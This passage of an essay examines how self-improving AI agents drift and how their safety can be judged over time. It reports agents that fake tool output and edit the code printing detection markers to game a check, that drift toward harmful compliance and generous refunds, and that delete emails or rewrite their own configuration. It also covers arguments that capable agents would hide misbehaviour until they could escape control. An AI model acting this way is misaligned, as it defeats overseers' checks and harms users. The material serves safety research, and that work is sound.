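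- The *explicit incentives* are what the search actually rewards. In an open-ended search they are often only a guess about what will lead to good results.
- The *agent incentives* are whatever the resulting agents come to pursue.

Biological evolution shows how far an objective and its results can diverge. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection to intelligence, yet it produced human beings. People pursue food and sex rather than reproduction itself, and they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues see benefits as well as failure in this divergence, because much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans stopped serving the goal that shaped them. A designer who ties an agent tightly to its objective, as much safety research recommends, may therefore lose some of what makes open-ended search attractive.

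Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes redirect the products of such a process afterwards. But the cane toads released in Australia did enormous ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The evidence is also mixed on whether evolution would take a similar course if it started again. Ecoffet and colleagues thought that open-ended search might turn out to have regularities people could exploit, and they made few confident recommendations. Sheth and colleagues treat unpredictability as inherent to open-ended systems, and no experiment has settled which view is right.

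One of the experiments proposed in 2020 could help estimate how long a safety judgement lasts. Researchers would run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random numbers and measure how far they diverge. The owner of the certified vacuum would have some reason to trust the certificate for a month if a hundred copies all stayed within the damage limit for that long, but not if three of them found the door handle in a week.

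### From new to harmful

A system can keep surprising people indefinitely without becoming more dangerous. Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo as open-ended, yet its policies could only place stones on a board. In the notation above, h(A) is zero for every item, so the estimated risk is zero however badly the observer predicts the next move.

If the worst thing a system can do within its limits is acceptable, we can judge it safe without predicting its behaviour. This counts against the claim by Sheth and colleagues that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. For example, a Go program that learns faster and plays stranger moves is no less safe. The trade-off may well be real for agents with access to email, laboratories or the internet, but it depends on that access and doesn't follow from novelty.

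The limits then have to hold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated and weren't. An agent that develops new behaviour may also find a way through the barrier that nobody thought to close.

The learnability half of the definition says that studying more items always improves an observer's predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that inspectors who keep studying an agent will be able to keep judging it. In the table, the observer has studied every earlier item and must predict the next one. The made-up losses fall by 1 bit for every ten items studied, as in the earlier example of an open-ended system. They also rise with the position of the item being predicted, by 2 bits for every ten places along the sequence in the first row and by 1 bit in the second.

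| Loss on the next item, in bits | Item 40 | Item 50 | Item 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later items get harder quickly | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Later items get harder slowly | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Both systems are novel and learnable. Even a perfectly diligent inspector falls further and further behind the first system, but can keep pace with the second. Determining which one a real agent resembles requires measurement.

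Hughes and colleagues point out that if people could no longer learn from a system, it would no longer be open-ended for them. The most alarming case, a system that has left its overseers behind, therefore falls outside the definition the argument starts from. Overseers also can't study a behaviour until the system has produced it. An inspector can learn a lot from a policy that floods a flat, but only after the damage is done. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this problem, in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

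After these objections, the argument still supports a narrower but important conclusion, that tests of an agent's earlier behaviour don't by themselves justify trust in its later behaviour. Relying on an old judgement also requires either limits that would hold against behaviour nobody foresaw or evidence that the agent changes slowly and in known ways. The novelty of later behaviour doesn't show whether it will be harmful. Sheth and colleagues concede a similar point about alignment, since their condition for it requires a notion of human values that novelty and learnability don't provide.

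### Agents that became less safe

Experiments can show whether real agents drift. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by changing their network weights, memory, tools or *workflow* (the sequence of steps they follow to handle a task). All of the agents began as language models trained on human text, and most had some safety training that they could lose.

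To study changes to the weights, the team tested models from Absolute Zero, in which one model writes and solves its own Python puzzles. Every model gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training than before, even though the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the team repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the puzzle training. A separate agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

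These comparisons are of a model before and after training, so they can't show that setting its own tasks is what harmed it. Earlier work that Shao and colleagues cite found that ordinary fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken safety training, so some of the loss may come from further training of any kind.

Agents also drifted with their weights frozen. The table gives the number of requests for malicious code that two agents refused, out of 160.

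| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies noted over three rounds of repairing software | 159 | 87 | 107 |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems | 58 | 9 | 21 |

The first agent used a large model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Its refusals fell by 72, but the number of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose by only 32, from 1 to 33, so many of the other answers were neither refusals nor working attacks. The fix was to instruct the agent to treat the memories as references and decide independently.

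The second agent's workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each problem and combined them, but the combining step was biased toward detailed answers. When the request was for malware, the detailed answer was the one that actually contacted an attacker's server. The fix for this agent was an instruction to consider safety when combining answers. Neither fix came close to restoring the original behaviour.

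Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the team asked an agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable up to round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten questions is a small test, but the cause is clear from the logs. In a related experiment with hand-written memories, one agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good feedback before.

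The study's results on tools are less relevant to drift. Agents created or reused insecure tools in 65.5% of 25 test cases on average, and even the best model rejected only about 7% of software packages with hidden malicious code. These figures show that agents choose tools carelessly, but they don't show that the agents got worse, because there is no measurement from before the agents began to change.

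Sheth and colleagues add reports about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can act on its users' accounts. In one, the agent deleted a user's emails after the program that condenses its history dropped an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

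These cases are weaker evidence than the experiments. The agent that deleted emails did something ordinary after losing one sentence of its instructions, so that case doesn't illustrate endless novelty. The configuration file is a much better example of drift, but the source cited for it is a guide to setting the agent's permissions, not an investigation. Nobody can estimate from such reports how often agents change themselves in this way.

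### When the agent can change the check

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a different weakness in safety judgements, which is that an agent may alter the evidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code to become a better programmer. The name comes from Schmidhuber's idea of a *Gödel machine*, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so this system tests its changes instead:

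1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own failures and proposes one improvement.
3. It edits its own code to make the improvement, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The language model inside the agent, a version of Claude, stayed frozen, and only the surrounding tools and instructions changed. After 80 rounds, the share of real software issues solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The agent did worse without the archive, when it could only build on its latest self, and also when the program that made the changes stayed fixed.

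As precautions, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, had people watch the changes, and archived every surviving version. The agents could not modify the procedure that selected and stored them. The team reports finding no harmful or malicious behaviour.

In another experiment, they applied the system to a safety problem. When the model had a long history to read, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it hadn't run anything. To detect this, the team's code printed special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. Any markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points, for never faking a result and for using tools in every call.

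After 150 rounds one agent had a perfect score, but the team also describes an agent that scored highly without solving the problem. An agent can score well by stopping the markers from being printed, because the check then finds nothing. The team had hidden the checking functions from the agents, which made this kind of gaming less frequent but didn't eliminate it, since the agents could still edit the code that printed the markers.

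A good test result supports a judgement about the safety of a self-modifying agent only if the agent can't change the measuring equipment. An ordinary robot vacuum can game its reward, but it can't alter the instruments used to inspect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping part of a self-modifying system unmodifiable, so that this part can evaluate the rest and stop it.

Later systems make it harder to decide when to test for safety. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. A test before release can't cover tools that the agent creates during a task.

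### Testing again

The natural response is to repeat the tests as the agent learns. Sheth and colleagues want continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change along with the agent and lightweight automatic monitors that pass doubtful cases to more careful ones. Shao and colleagues recommend testing each change before it takes effect, recording it in a log the agent can't edit, and keeping a tested version to return to. These measures don't require predicting what the agent will become.

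The number of test trials needed depends on how rare the failures are. If an agent passes all 160 requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 2%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A fixed model needs these trials only once, but an agent that updates every night would need them again every day.

The refund agent shows that a single conversation can change an agent's behaviour substantially, so testers can't safely save effort by assuming that a small change to the agent has only a small effect on its behaviour. Sheth and colleagues also propose a budget for how much successive items may differ. This would give overseers more time but slow discovery, and a hundred small steps could still take the agent far from the last thoroughly tested version.

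An operator can restore last week's version of the agent in minutes, but that won't undo some of its effects, such as the refunds it has issued and especially any files it has published.

### Permission to continue

People can require a justification for further training instead of testing a finished agent. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue.

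Safety cases suit an agent that keeps learning because the developer has to explain why evidence about today's agent also covers next month's. A safety case for AlphaGo would be short, since nothing it learns lets it act outside the game of Go. For an agent with internet access, the developer would have to argue that the barriers would hold against a more capable version, or that training will stop when specified warning signs appear. The case would also need to state when it expires, such as when the agent gets a new tool or its test scores jump.

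The value of a developer's safety case depends on who checks it. The developer has the best information but also the strongest interest in continuing, and outside reviewers may not have enough access to notice what the case omits. Requiring a safety case for every experiment with a simulated walker would also slow down harmless research.

Developers can pause training without first showing that further training would be safe. In August 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Pausing particular environments is less disruptive than stopping all training, and it limits what the agent can learn to do. But a pause only delays the risk if the developers resume without better barriers or tests, and a company that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors.

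The EU's AI Act addresses continued learning directly. It requires an assessment of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, before they reach the market, and a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that a system makes by continuing to learn don't require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the original one. This works well for a medical program that will adjust a few thresholds to local patients, but poorly for an open-ended agent, which is meant to learn things its provider couldn't have listed.

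The Act also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The refund agent's ratings came from its own generosity, so a similar loop can arise even when the model doesn't change. Critics of heavy regulation would say that repeated assessments could make useful adaptation too expensive. That objection is fair for small, well-understood updates, but much less so for an agent that can rewrite its own instructions.

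### Deciding not to build it

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, consider agents that plan over long periods, especially those trained by RL. They argue that testing can't show whether the most capable of these agents are safe because, as Byrnes also argues, a capable enough agent has a reason to behave well until it can seize control of its reward.

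"Regulating advanced artificial agents" (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that developers can't safely test whether a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent would escape human control. A dangerous agent would pass any test that gave it no real opportunity to escape, and might escape during a test that did. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't be allowed to build long-term planning agents beyond a certain capability, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

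The events of 2026 partly support both sides of this dilemma. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so testing capable agents can itself cause harm. But OpenAI's internal tests detected the model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and METR's tests detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. Those tests were informative because the models didn't hide their behaviour, or didn't hide it well enough.

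A critic can also object that there is a middle ground, in which an agent wrongly believes that it has an opportunity. The AISI and the companies already run attacks on simulated targets. These tests become less reliable the better an agent is at recognising a simulation, and an agent that learned in simulated worlds may be unusually good at that.

The proposal by Cohen and colleagues requires regulators to identify dangerous agents before anyone builds one, from signs such as the computing power and training methods used. The limit is hard to set in practice, because one that is too low would forbid useful planners and one that is too high would come too late. A ban in one country would also do little if developers elsewhere carried on.

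Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative, *Scientist AI*, in 2025. It would combine a world model that proposes theories to explain data with a second component that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The theorem about world models implies that a broadly capable agent must have learned to predict its world. Scientist AI would also make predictions, but it would have no goals and take no actions.

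Its designers also want Scientist AI to act as a guard against harm from other agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. This is close to the threshold rule of Sheth and colleagues, but applied to each action instead of once to the whole system, so the judgement would always be up to date. The estimates would still have to be accurate in new situations. If the guard has seen nothing like a plan before, it may only be able to justify a wide range of probabilities, and the operator must then choose between blocking many harmless plans and letting some dangerous ones through.

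Another objection to calling such a system non-agentic is that anyone could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answers. Restricting access could prevent that, but then the safety would come partly from the restriction. Scientist AI would also give up what Silver and Sutton most want from experience, the freedom to act, see what happens and choose the next experiment accordingly. People could run the experiments it suggests, but then it would learn only as fast as human laboratories could run them.
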